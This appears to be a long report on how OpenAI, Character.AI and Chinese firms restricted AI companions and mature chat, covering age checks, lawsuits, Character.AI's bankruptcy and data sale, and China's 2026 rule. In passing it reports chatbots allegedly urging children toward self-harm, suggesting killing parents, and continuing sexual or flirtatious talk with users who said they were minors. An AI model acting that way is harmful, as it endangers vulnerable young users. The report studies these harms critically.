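Separating adults from teenagers was also meant to let OpenAI relax some rules. In October 2025, Altman announced a plan to allow erotic and other mature content for verified adults, which the press came to call adult mode. The same month, in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI introduced a council of outside researchers to advise it on wellbeing and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI had already consulted many of the members informally, including on parental controls. The council had no veto, since OpenAI said it would remain accountable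 for its decisions.

The council's best-documented advice was against adult mode. Its members unanimously objected when OpenAI briefed them in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI-generated erotica could lead to unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to reach it. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT.

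The error rate of OpenAI's age system supported the objection about minors. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* relays from the same investigation that the system had at one point classified about 12 per cent of underage users as adults. That rate might be tolerable for a violent short story, but it is much harder to defend for erotica. Limiting the feature to text, as OpenAI reportedly intended, would reduce some risks, but users could still become dependent through text alone.

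OpenAI kept working on adult mode after the January briefing. It delayed the launch twice and shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026, after objections from staff, advisers and investors (The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). The company said it first wanted research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment (Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans*, 2026). The council's advice closely matches this explanation, but it did not stop the project in January, so the later objections from investors and staff may have mattered more.

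In September 2026, adult mode still had no launch date. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) ("ChatGPT considers allowing an adult content option") described it as postponed, not cancelled. By then, adults had spent eight months under a system that might ask them to prove their age, without the most publicised freedom that was supposed to come with it.

### ChatGPT for Teens

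On 18 August 2026, OpenAI restricted younger users further by launching ChatGPT for Teens, a stricter version for users aged 13 to 17. The launch followed criticism and legal complaints that ChatGPT had driven some users to suicide (CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure*, 2026). Bonifacic (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today* that the company would try to enrol all young users automatically. The new version therefore depends on age prediction.

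The technology columnist Mike Elgan describes the teenage version of ChatGPT in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026). It tightens the limits on self-harm, eating disorders, violence and dangerous activities. It blocks romantic and sexual chats completely, and it must not suggest that it is conscious or has feelings for the user. Teenagers or parents can set study hours, during which ChatGPT guides students towards an answer instead of supplying it. Parents with linked accounts, who could already get alerts about some serious risks, can now also get them about eating disorders, but they can't read the conversations.

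*ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure* (Tangermann, 2026) describes an early test that went badly. A Business Insider reporter opened an account for an invented 15-year-old and asked for an 800-word essay on *The Crucible*. ChatGPT refused at first, but after a little pushback it wrote a 608-word "model essay" and then a 776-word one. OpenAI replied that the product was only just rolling out. The test is a poor guide to whether the safety limits held, because a request for an essay is much less serious than a conversation about self-harm.

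In October, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, published a broader assessment. It tested ChatGPT for Teens, found failures in five key areas and called the product an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* that safeguards OpenAI had promised weren't working as described. The assessment came seven weeks after the launch, when the product's newness was a weaker excuse.

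Better age prediction would not fix the weakness these findings expose. In the example above, even the strict setting does no more than put 48,000 minors into the teenage version. If that version gives them harmful answers, sorting them correctly has achieved little, and the wrongly flagged adults have been restricted without protecting the children.

### Whether sorting by age settles the dispute

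In the petition *Let Users Choose*, some of GPT-4o's defenders had proposed sorting users by age. OpenAI started age prediction on 20 January 2026 and announced GPT-4o's retirement nine days later. Verifying their age did not help adults with the two things that most angered GPT-4o's users, the model's retirement and safety routing. OpenAI did not offer GPT-4o to verified adults, and it does not promise them an exemption from routing, because verification removes only the teenage protections.

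Elgan, by contrast, argues that if OpenAI knows how to make ChatGPT less addictive and less prone to imitate affection, it should do so for everyone, and that only profit explains why it hasn't. He overstates this, since OpenAI's October 2025 retraining changed the default model for adults too, and many adults had loudly asked for the warmth he wants removed. But he is right that age is only a rough guide to who is in danger. Several people whose families have sued OpenAI were adults, so an age check would have left them with the standard version.

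Sorting users by age works best where the risk depends mostly on age, as with sexual roleplay, but it creates a privacy problem that did not exist when ChatGPT treated everyone alike. Adults who want intimate or dark conversations have the most reason to verify their age, but they may also be the least willing to link a passport to the account that holds those conversations. Altman wrote that these may be among the most personally sensitive accounts people ever have. Persona's seven-day deletion limits the exposure, but users have to trust that it happens.

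ChatGPT now automatically estimates users' ages and judges whether their messages are sensitive. OpenAI lets most adults challenge the age estimate with a selfie, but it has announced no similar way for users to show that a message classed as sensitive was only affectionate.

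## Closing open-ended chat to minors: Character.AI

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat, the app's main activity, within four weeks. The company went ahead despite protests and never reversed the decision. ChatGPT lets teenagers chat freely outside a list of restricted subjects, whereas Character.AI's ban covers every subject. The ban therefore doesn't depend on a filter catching dangerous messages, though the company must know which users are minors.

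### How the ban worked

The deadline was 25 November, 27 days after the announcement. GPT-4o's users later got 15 days' notice, and Replika's got none. Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025) that teenagers could chat for two hours a day at first, and that this limit would fall over the following weeks. The falling limit gave teenagers a chance to cut down gradually, although two hours a day still allowed a long conversation every evening.

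The company promised minors ways to make videos, stories and streams with the characters in place of chat. Suppose a 15-year-old has talked to a character every night about her parents' divorce. After the ban, she can put the character in a video or a story, but she can't talk to it about the divorce. The new features are a reasonable substitute for users who mainly invented adventures, but they offer much less to users who confided in a character, and these attachments worried the company's critics most.

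Karandeep Anand, the chief executive at the time, said the company's own software would first estimate a user's age from behaviour, alongside tools from Persona. If doubt remained, the user would have to provide a face scan or an identity document. OpenAI introduced a similar system three months later, but an adult mistaken for a minor loses more on Character.AI, which removes open-ended chat altogether.

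### The company's reasons

Character.AI said that regulators and news reports had raised questions about what teenagers might encounter in its chats, and about how open-ended chat might affect them even if the content filters worked perfectly. The second question explains why it chose a ban, since a better filter could stop a character from flirting with a child but could not stop the child from relying on a polite character for all her companionship.

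Anand admitted that the long-term effects on teenagers were unknown. This uncertainty can support a ban, because good studies take years and a company may not want to wait for them if the possible harm includes suicide. But it is also a reason to doubt the ban, since the unknown effects could include benefits that some teenagers would now lose. Nor does it explain the timing, because Character.AI had been open to the public for about three years and had known no more about the long-term effects when it let teenagers in.

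The company called its steps "more conservative than our peers" in a statement quoted by Giella in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. That was a fair description in October 2025, when Meta, for example, was preparing controls that would let parents block their children from chatting with AI characters, as Nolan noted. Paternalism is easier to defend for children than for adults, because children's judgement is still developing and somebody else, usually a parent, already makes many decisions for them. Meta's plan left the decision with parents, whereas Character.AI overrode even those who were content for their children to chat.

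### The families' lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024, minutes after messaging a Character.AI chatbot. He had been in a sexual and romantic relationship with one of the site's characters, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026). His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company later that year. Two families in Texas then sued over children aged 11 and 17. They alleged that a chatbot told one child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

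There is a practical argument for closing chat to all minors instead of answering each allegation with a narrower safeguard, such as a filter on sexual content or a detector for talk of self-harm. Character.AI's users created the characters, and if the company removed them one at a time, some children would encounter each harmful one before the company found it. Reporters kept finding characters it had missed. Nolan describes an investigation that found a chatbot modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which had been used in more than 3,000 conversations and kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI later took it down.

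In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, which the families had also sued, settled several of the cases. The terms are confidential, and the filings contained no admission of liability, according to the law firm Wisner Baum. These cases therefore ended without a court ruling on whether the chatbots caused the deaths and injuries.

Legal pressure continued when Kentucky sued the company on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first chatbot harm suit by a state. Pennsylvania sued in May over a character that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist. The ban could limit harm that might lead to future lawsuits, but it gave the company no defence for earlier conversations.

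### Regulators and new laws on companion chatbots

Government scrutiny grew quickly in the months before the ban. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Character.AI had deceptively marketed its chatbots as mental health tools. A week later, the attorneys general of 44 jurisdictions wrote to Character.AI and other AI companies and promised to use all their powers to protect children from "predatory" AI products. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, to explain how they protected children and made money from their attention.

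California's governor signed a law on companion chatbots on 13 October 2025, 16 days before Character.AI's announcement. New York had also passed one that year. Both laws cover systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by asking for and remembering personal details, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*. Both require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to have procedures for preventing harm. California's law also requires audits and further protections for minors, including break reminders at least every three hours.

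Neither law, as passed in 2025, required companies to exclude minors. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 28 October 2025, would have barred minors from AI companions and made companies verify ages. Character.AI announced its ban the next day. The company can hardly have designed the policy overnight, so the bill's introduction probably didn't cause it, though executives may have known that such a proposal was coming.

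Character.AI did more than the law required, but it had strong self-interested reasons to do so. A voluntary ban might persuade regulators to be lenient and would reduce the number of children who could be hurt and whose families might then sue. The timing suggests that the company acted when it did because of outside pressure, whatever its executives believed about the danger.

### Objections from teenagers, adults and bereaved parents

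Some teenagers pleaded with the company online and started petitions to keep open-ended chat. They had less leverage than the adults who campaigned for Replika and GPT-4o, because few had much money to withhold and they couldn't credibly ask to be treated as adults. Their most heartfelt arguments could also count against them, since a teenager who writes that she can't sleep without talking to her character is describing the dependence the ban was meant to prevent.

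Suddenly losing a chatbot can hurt a teenager who depends on it. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families suing Character.AI, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not addressed the psychological impact of cutting young users off. She also argued that it had kept the design features that encourage dependence in both adults and children. The protesting teenagers opposed the ban, but they agreed with Jain that abrupt removal could do harm.

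Bereaved parents mainly complained that the company had waited too long. Garcia said the change came too late because her son was already dead. Her criticism is hard to answer, since the company could have excluded minors at any time, and in late 2025 it was acting on a danger she had described in her lawsuit a year earlier.

Many adults who objected to the age checks didn't want to give a companion app a face scan or an identity document to prove their age, but had no wish to defend chat for minors. The company promised to protect that information, but the promise depended on the company surviving, and it was bankrupt within a year.

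### What is known about the ban's effects

Character.AI did not restore open-ended chat for minors. Giella's November 2026 article lists the ban among the company's safety measures, followed by others the company announced in 2026, such as closer monitoring of conversations and links to mental health support. Character.AI offered no equivalent of the legacy access that Replika gave older accounts, so minors could regain open-ended chat only by turning 18 or passing as adults.

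There is little public evidence on how many teenagers passed as adults. When the company went bankrupt, it had about 21 million American accounts, of which 2.1 million were registered to minors. Those accounts may have been dormant or used only for stories, so the figure doesn't show that the ban failed. It also doesn't measure evasion, because minors who successfully posed as adults would be counted among the other 19 million.

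Migration to other apps is just as hard to measure. Teenagers had plenty of alternatives, including the AI companion apps Replika, Nomi and Chai, whose makers the attorneys general had also addressed in their letter. If a banned teenager moved to an app with weaker safeguards, the ban made Character.AI safer but didn't protect her. If she went back to texting her friends, it may have done her a lot of good. Figures on teenagers' use of Character.AI alone can't show which of these happened.

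Researchers could study the question by comparing users who were just under the cut-off age of 18 in November 2025 with those who were just over it, since the two groups would otherwise be much alike. They would need measures of sleep, mood and time spent with friends from before and after the deadline, and a record of which other chatbots each person used. They would still learn little about 13-year-olds, who may be both more vulnerable and more likely to adapt.

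### Why the company went bankrupt

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, less than a year after the ban took effect, but its financial trouble began before the ban. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) summarises a court declaration in which the company's investment banker dated its financial and operational problems back several years. In August 2025, two months before it announced the ban, the company had already hired another bank to find buyers or investors.

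The company told the court that it could not bring in enough cash because of high costs, together with potential liabilities from lawsuits and its dealings with regulators, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Colin Adams, chief executive by then, blamed the bankruptcy on "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*). Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026) puts more weight on the cash the company was burning.

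The ban may have worsened Character.AI's finances by reducing advertising and subscription income, but it may also have helped them by cutting computing costs. Outsiders would need the company's income and computing costs for each age group to tell which effect was larger.

There is better evidence that the lawsuits kept buyers away. The first bank approached about 28 possible buyers and investors. The banker said they liked the product and its devoted users but consistently replied that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. The search produced one proposal, which the company could not use. The bank's work ended in August 2026, so neither the ban nor the January settlements had solved the problem by then.

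The search for a buyer also makes the ban weaker evidence of sincere concern. If lawsuits against a company are deterring buyers, it has a commercial reason to stop its chatbots from talking to children. The declaration doesn't establish that executives thought this way in October 2025, but the dates make it plausible.

### What the auction bids were worth

When it filed for bankruptcy, Character.AI already had a deal to license its technology to Disney, which had paid $7.5 million of the $20 million price in advance. Disney did not want the app, and Rijo expected it to close unless another buyer appeared by mid-December, so whether adults kept their characters would probably depend on the auction.

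Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered in Delaware on 13 November 2026, came forward as a buyer. Character.AI chose it the next day as the opening bidder, whose offer sets the minimum for an auction. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret. On 24 November, the judge approved the bidder on condition that the company name the backer. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

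Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, and Character.AI announced the result the next day. Press reports gave different prices because they referred to different bids or to only the cash portion of a bid.

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $10 million | Opening cash offer from Smirks and Pangs, which would also take on some liabilities |
| $24.7 million | Cash in its winning bid |
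| Over $32 million | The whole winning bid, including non-cash items |
| $22.5 million | Cash in the backup bid from Immersive Holdings, which also had a non-cash part |
| $20 million | Disney's separate licence |

*Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (The News International, 2026) gives the cash figure for the winning bid, and *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) gives the backup bid. The company's notice gives only the total of over $32 million, so the non-cash items must be worth more than $7 million. The cash would cover about three months of losses at the reported rate of $8 million to $9 million a month. Unless the new owner cuts costs or raises income, adults who keep their characters through this sale could face another closure fairly soon.

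### The dispute over the chats

Users would get little from the platform without their conversations, but those conversations are also the data the states most want to protect. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) put the number of affected American accounts at more than 21 million. The records for sale include messages to "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders, IP addresses, which can help identify a user, and risk scores that Character.AI had assigned to flagged users in order to protect them.

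The states first objected in October, when they told the judge that the company should not sell the data until it had dealt with privacy and the protection of minors (Law360's *AGs Say Character.AI Chats Must Be Protected In Ch. 11 Sale*). The court approved the bidding rules over their objections on 4 November. Two days later, Rijo reported in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) that the draft contract contained none of the states' nine conditions. At that point, the opening offer depended on a court order to move the chats without asking users for further consent, according to Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026).

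By late November, the coalition had grown from 40 attorneys general to 42, representing 41 states and the District of Columbia. They argued that the sale would break state law and the company's privacy policy, which told users, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration." Constantin explained in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) that the proposed terms would not require the buyer to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. The states asked the court to reject the terms or at least exclude children's conversations and other sensitive information from the sale.

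Character.AI met part of that minimum demand by leaving minors' accounts out of the sale. It denied selling information to a data buyer, saying that Smirks and Pangs was buying the app to keep it running. That is a fair point about the purpose of the sale, but the states wanted written limits because a buyer that intends to run an app can still use its data for something else later.

The exclusion also leaves gaps. A 19-year-old's account may contain chats she wrote at 15, and the states specifically objected to the sale of conversations that users had as minors. The exclusion also depends on the same age checks as the ban. If a hypothetical 5 per cent of the roughly 19 million accounts not registered to minors belonged to children, the buyer would receive about 950,000 children's accounts. Even a much lower rate would affect many children.

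Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the company may have built its models with data it had no right to collect or use, and that the court should pause the sale until it knows whether this happened. If the company trained its models on children's chats, neither removing accounts nor leaving the original messages out of the sale would remove what the models had learned from them. But the company is losing money every month, and during a long pause it might have to close the app before anyone could buy it.

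Judge Brendan Shannon has yet to approve either sale. If he approves them after the hearing on 7 and 8 December, Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month. The states also want the new owner to keep the safeguards that companion chatbot laws require. Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain Character.AI's safety standards, but the company's announcement of the sale does not specifically mention the ban on open-ended chat for minors.

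Leaving minors' accounts out of the sale protects their privacy, but it also means they lose what they kept after the ban. For example, a 17-year-old who stayed on the app for its stories and hoped to resume her old conversations at 18 would find that her characters and chat history had not moved to the new owner.

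## Companion features closed under a state rule: China, 2026

In July 2026, two of China's most popular chatbot apps, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, removed the custom agents that many people used as friends or partners. Tencent, the company behind WeChat, had withdrawn a similar feature from its assistant Yuanbao on 30 June. A national rule on emotional chatbots took effect on 15 July. Unlike Character.AI, which had shut minors out of open-ended chat before any law required it to, the Chinese companies had a new rule to obey. But the rule allowed adults to keep AI companions, and the companies removed the agents for adults as well.

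### What the rule requires

The Cyberspace Administration of China (the country's internet regulator) and four other government departments issued the Interim Measures on anthropomorphic (humanlike) AI interaction services on 10 April 2026. The law firm City-Yuwa (シティユーワ法律事務所) translated all 32 articles into Japanese in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

The Measures apply to services for the public in China that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide sustained emotional interaction, such as care, companionship or support. Tools for customer service, question answering, work assistance, education and research are exempt unless they involve sustained emotional interaction. The regulator's draft for comment (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) was broader, covering emotional interaction with a humanlike AI whether or not it was sustained, and its definition listed no exemptions.

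Article 8 forbids companies to indulge users excessively, induce emotional dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships, but it is unclear whether inducing dependence is an offence by itself. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) puts an "or" before the damage to relationships, which would make it one. 郭 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*, gives the Chinese wording, in which the damage comes at the end of a single clause, so a court might treat it as a necessary part of the offence. If a widower talks to an agent every night but still sees his friends as often as before, the company may have broken the rule under the first reading but not under the second. Under Article 10, companies also may not aim to replace social contact, control users psychologically or get them addicted.

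Companies may not offer minors virtual partners, virtual relatives or similar intimate relationships, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other humanlike service. Companies must also identify minors and move them into a special mode with options such as time limits and regular reminders of reality. Parents must be able to block particular characters and limit spending. The rule is less strict than Character.AI's ban because a 16-year-old may still chat freely with a character such as a teacher.

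Users of any age must get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and another if the company notices signs of dependence. When a user asks to leave, the service must end the conversation promptly. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must try to calm them and encourage them to seek help. If a user is clearly at risk of suicide or self-harm, the company must intervene and promptly contact a guardian or emergency contact, whose details it must collect at registration. The final text does not require a human to take over the conversation, although the Economic Observer's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026) ("Your AI partner is about to be forced offline") reports that it does.

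The Measures give users little protection when a service ends. Article 20 requires the company to tell users in advance but sets no minimum notice period, and a prompt announcement is enough if advance notice is impossible. Article 16 requires companies to let users copy and delete their chat records, but it doesn't specify a format or require a way to copy everything at once. No article requires a company to keep a character running or help users move one to another service.

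No article of the rule prohibits AI partners for adults, and Article 6 encourages companies to develop companionship for older people. MiniMax, which runs the companion app Xingye, told the Economic Observer that it had a compliance plan and expected no major changes to its business. For *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026) ("Drawing safety boundaries for AI companionship"), a reporter for the overseas edition of People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, tried several apps that were still running. EVE and MoMood now required adults to enter their name, identity number and an emergency contact's phone number, and some platforms locked minors out between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. Stanciuc (2026), in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*, writes that the rule "forced" ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to withdraw their companions, but the apps still running show that withdrawal was not the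 only option.

### Why the companies removed every agent

In their notices, Doubao cited "product function adjustments" and Qwen cited upgrades and maintenance. Neither mentioned the rule or users' wellbeing. But an anonymous ByteDance employee told the Economic Observer that the Measures were the direct cause, because the compliance demands were extremely high and the risk was too great. The closing date of 15 July supports this account.

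The number of agents was a large part of the problem. According to Sixth Tone, Doubao had 26 million monthly users and more than 8 million agents in May 2024. By June 2026, it had 382 million monthly users. The employee said a platform this size could hardly review so many user-made characters before and during conversations to the standard the rule required.

Removing only the romantic agents would not have solved this, because users could turn other agents into partners. The employee said some people had started romances with agents built for practising spoken English. 张 (2026), in *从“功能漂移”到“成本倒逼”*, calls this "functional drift". In 张's analysis, the Measures apply only to services that imitate human traits, continue over time and involve emotional interaction. A language tutor can therefore come under the rule because of how one student talks to it, even if the company has changed nothing.

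Companies also couldn't be sure what the rule covered. Xue Jun, a law professor at Peking University, told National Business Daily that people understand "emotion" differently and that some companies would rather suspend a service than risk breaking the rule (*AI拟人化新规正式落地*, "New rules on humanlike AI take effect," 2026). 董 and 汪 (2026) also find the definitions unclear. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, they propose combining a general definition with a list of examples and separating the duties of direct and indirect providers.

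Under the Measures, regulators can order a company to stop the service, and app stores must check compliance and may remove an app that breaks the rules. If ByteDance kept companions inside Doubao, a violation could put its main app at risk. The fines alone don't explain the companies' caution. They are limited to 100,000 yuan for serious violations, or 200,000 yuan (about $29,000) if someone's life or health has suffered, and these limits apply where no other law sets a penalty.

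A company that runs ordinary tools and companions in one app has to apply two sets of rules with the same safety system. This helps explain why ByteDance removed agents from Doubao but kept its companion app, Maoxiang. Maoxiang had about 257,000 daily users in May 2026, so losing it would hurt the company far less than losing Doubao. He Qianggao, a lawyer quoted by the Economic Observer, called this separation "physical isolation" and considered it the cleanest solution.

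钛媒体's *豆包、千问，挥刀砍向数字生命* ("Doubao and Qwen take a knife to digital life") argues that money was the real reason. Companions were costly to run and moderate, while most users paid nothing. In late June, Doubao had launched a paid service for office work and other complex tasks. Weak revenue probably made ByteDance and Alibaba less willing to pay for compliance, but it does not explain why they closed the feature when they did. Without the rule, they might have charged for agents or let the feature decline more slowly.

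### Notice and access to old conversations

IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026) ("Doubao agents to go offline on 15 July") reported Doubao's notice on the evening of Friday 3 July. Some other outlets dated the notice to Saturday. Qwen's notice followed on Saturday morning, according to Chen's *Are we human?* (2026).

Qwen closed the feature in two stages. Its notices, as described in 羊城晚报's *豆包、千问：7月15日，智能体功能将下线* (2026), set 10 July as the closing date for humanlike and user-made agents and 15 July for the rest. People who had created a companion on Qwen therefore got six days' notice, about half of what reports mentioning only 15 July suggest. The two stages also explain why 程 could still open some of Qwen's recommended agents on the afternoon of 15 July, as reported in *告别“赛博恋人”？* ("Farewell to cyber lovers?", 2026).

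The rule is no excuse for such short notice. The companies had known since 10 April when it would take effect, but ByteDance did not tell Doubao's users about the closure until 12 weeks later. It may have needed some of that time to decide whether it could comply, but it could have warned users that closure was possible. Yuanbao's closure and the first stage of Qwen's came before 15 July, so the new duties to give notice and let users copy their records did not yet apply.

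Doubao let users view and save their agents' settings and conversations until 15 October, after the agents had closed, but Qwen's users lost access as soon as theirs closed. TechNode's *ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen to shut down AI agent features* (2026) wrongly states that the October deadline applied to both apps. 钛媒体 wrongly reports that Qwen gave users no way to keep their data. Qwen had advised them in its notice to copy, screenshot or export conversations before the closing date.

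Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents*, write that Doubao users could "view and export" their history, but the only methods suggested in the notice were taking screenshots and sharing selected conversations as text. The Economic Observer found no one-click export, and one user, who expected to have tens of thousands of messages, had to scroll through and tick them individually. At two seconds a message, selecting 35,000 messages would take more than 19 hours.

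According to the notice, ByteDance would handle the data under its privacy policy after 15 October, and users would no longer be able to view or recover it in Doubao. Ma and Zhang also report that ByteDance would permanently delete the data on that date, but the notice contained no promise to erase the conversations from the company's systems.

A later closure shows that better export is possible. On 8 October 2026, Tencent announced that on 9 November it would close Yuanqi, a platform for building agents that businesses could connect to services such as WeChat accounts. 杨 (2026), in *腾讯元器将于 11 月 9 日停止服务，所创建智能体将不再可用* ("Tencent Yuanqi to close on 9 November"), describes a tool that let users export agents' settings, workflows and conversation records. 杨 (2026), in *腾讯元器停止服务，明年 1 月起不再受理数据导出申请* ("Tencent Yuanqi closes"), reports that Tencent also offered refunds for unused credit. Yuanqi was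 partly a business product, so Tencent may have had stronger commercial reasons to treat its users well.

| | Doubao agents | Qwen humanlike and user-made agents | Yuanqi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice given | 12 days | 6 days | 32 days |
| Closing date | 15 July | 10 July | 9 November |
| Access to old chats after closing | Until 15 October | None | Export requests until 9 January 2027 |
| How users could save chats | Screenshots or shared text | Copying, screenshots or export before closing | Export tool |
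| Suggested replacement | New agents in Maoxiang | None | Two other Tencent products |

### What survived the move to Maoxiang

Doubao's notice told users that they could create new agents in Maoxiang. Some reports call this migration, but accounts differ on what users could transfer. The Economic Observer reports that they could transfer some data but not the memory of past conversations, while 钛媒体 writes that they had to rebuild and train their agents from nothing. Either way, a new character could have the old one's name and persona but not its memories. According to Sixth Tone, the two apps' servers were not connected, which made users doubt that their characters would be the same.

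One user gave up on Maoxiang because of its advertisements, different interface and limits on use. After 15 to 20 minutes of chat, her "energy" in the app ran out, and she had to wait, watch an advertisement or subscribe for 25 yuan a month (less than $4). The limit may reduce overuse, but it looks more like a source of revenue than a wellbeing safeguard because the app sells a way around it.

Another woman had built a Doubao agent in November 2025 to resemble her former boyfriend, using details of his personality and recordings of his voice. By the closure, she and the agent had exchanged more than 35,000 messages. She transferred her data to Maoxiang and paid for another version on a third platform, but told Sixth Tone that neither felt the same.

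### How users resisted

Users posted one-star reviews, called the companies and uninstalled the apps. Some tried to revive their companions by uploading old conversations to other services. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a social media campaign that urged people to call the companies and the authorities. The woman whose agent resembled her former boyfriend also joined a "rights-protection group", a common Chinese term for people who organise to pursue a complaint. Many users offered to pay the companies to keep their agents.

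According to 钛媒体, users also regarded the agents they had spent months developing as their own property, and argued that a company had no right to take them from people who had broken no rules. Chinese law does not clearly settle who owns such an agent. Even if a user owned the persona text and chat records, that would not oblige ByteDance to keep running the model that produced the replies.

There is no good measure of how many people protested. 程 found 344 complaints about agents on a consumer complaints platform on 15 July, but the examples concerned unnamed apps. One was an older kind of dispute, about an "AI girlfriend" subscription whose unlimited chat turned out to cost extra. Another came from a self-described minor, who said an app had changed a companion character they had paid for and restricted its flirtatious roles. The new rule was meant to prevent minors from having such companions,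 but the user still had reason to complain about losing what they had paid for.

Press interviews give a clearer picture of what users lost than of how many protested. Li Linlin, 24, had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years and told the Associated Press that she never got to say goodbye. The Economic Observer spoke to Ruirui, a student about to start her last year of high school, who had talked for more than 200 days with an agent modelled on a singer she liked. Other pupils had mocked her because of a condition affecting her legs, so she instructed the agent, "Don't look down on me." When she mentioned her legs, it described pushing her in a wheelchair through a foreign city at sunset instead of repeatedly telling her to go to hospital. Ruirui is probably a minor, and her account shows how a safeguard for young people can also take away something that comforts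 them.

### The suspicion about birth rates

Many Chinese users suspected that the government wanted women to give up AI partners and have children. China's population is shrinking, and official policy encourages larger families. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer in Chengdu, told the Associated Press that any app that kept women too engaged to give birth would be banned. She was not especially attached to AI, but said it had helped her when she moved to the city and knew nobody her age.

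The rule's published text does not mention births or marriage. Jiang (2026), in *Top cyberspace regulator to regulate AI services that offer emotional interaction*, reports that the regulator's stated reasons are harm to minors, threats to information security, risks to health and safety, and ethical problems. Some of the rule's language, such as its ban on services that aim to replace social contact, makes the suspicion understandable, but that ban would also cover services used by a lonely widower or a boy who has stopped playing with his friends.

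The rule would also be a poor way to raise the birth rate, because it bans virtual partners for minors and allows them for adults. The government may still have hoped for this without saying so, but the evidence is circumstantial. Much of it depends on the companies' decision to take agents away from adults, which the rule did not require.

### The case for the rule

Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that psychological risks seen in the United States gave Beijing a strong incentive to tighten its rules. China had cases too. National Business Daily cited a June 2025 report about an app whose character kept sending sexual messages to a girl after she said she was 10. The app reportedly also led her to cut her wrists.

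Defenders also cite surveys of schoolchildren. A team from Wenzhou Kangning Hospital surveyed more than 40,000 pupils and found that about 13 per cent used AI so much that it interfered with their normal lives, according to Zhejiang Daily's *给AI的“人情味”划条红线* (2026) ("Drawing a red line for AI's human touch"). In a survey of more than 8,500 pupils by the China Youth and Children Research Center, nearly half said they turned to AI when something troubled them. These figures support concern about children, although asking a chatbot for advice is not necessarily harmful. The surveys covered AI in general and did not include adults who use companions.

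A better argument for regulating adult companions comes from the legal scholar 陈姿含, who argues in 法治日报's *从拟人化互动服务管理看人工智能治理中的规范延展* (2026) that messages can each comply with content rules and still manipulate the user together, over many conversations. The regulator therefore also has to look at the product's design and goals. Sixth Tone's account of the former boyfriend's replica gives an example. The woman said that chatting had become an addiction and made her cling to the past, and she began to value the agent above her real memories of the relationship, though she would still pay to have it back.

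Some defenders of the rule think the closures went beyond its purpose. Huang Wenhong, a researcher at a government-affiliated institute, told Science and Technology Daily (*AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线*, "Humanlike AI services must not cross red lines", 2026) that the rule put guardrails around custom agents without holding them back. That may have been the intention, but regulators wrote a vague definition, and companies faced serious risks if they misjudged it. Closing the feature for everyone was a predictable response, even if no article of the rule required it.

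### What had returned by December 2026

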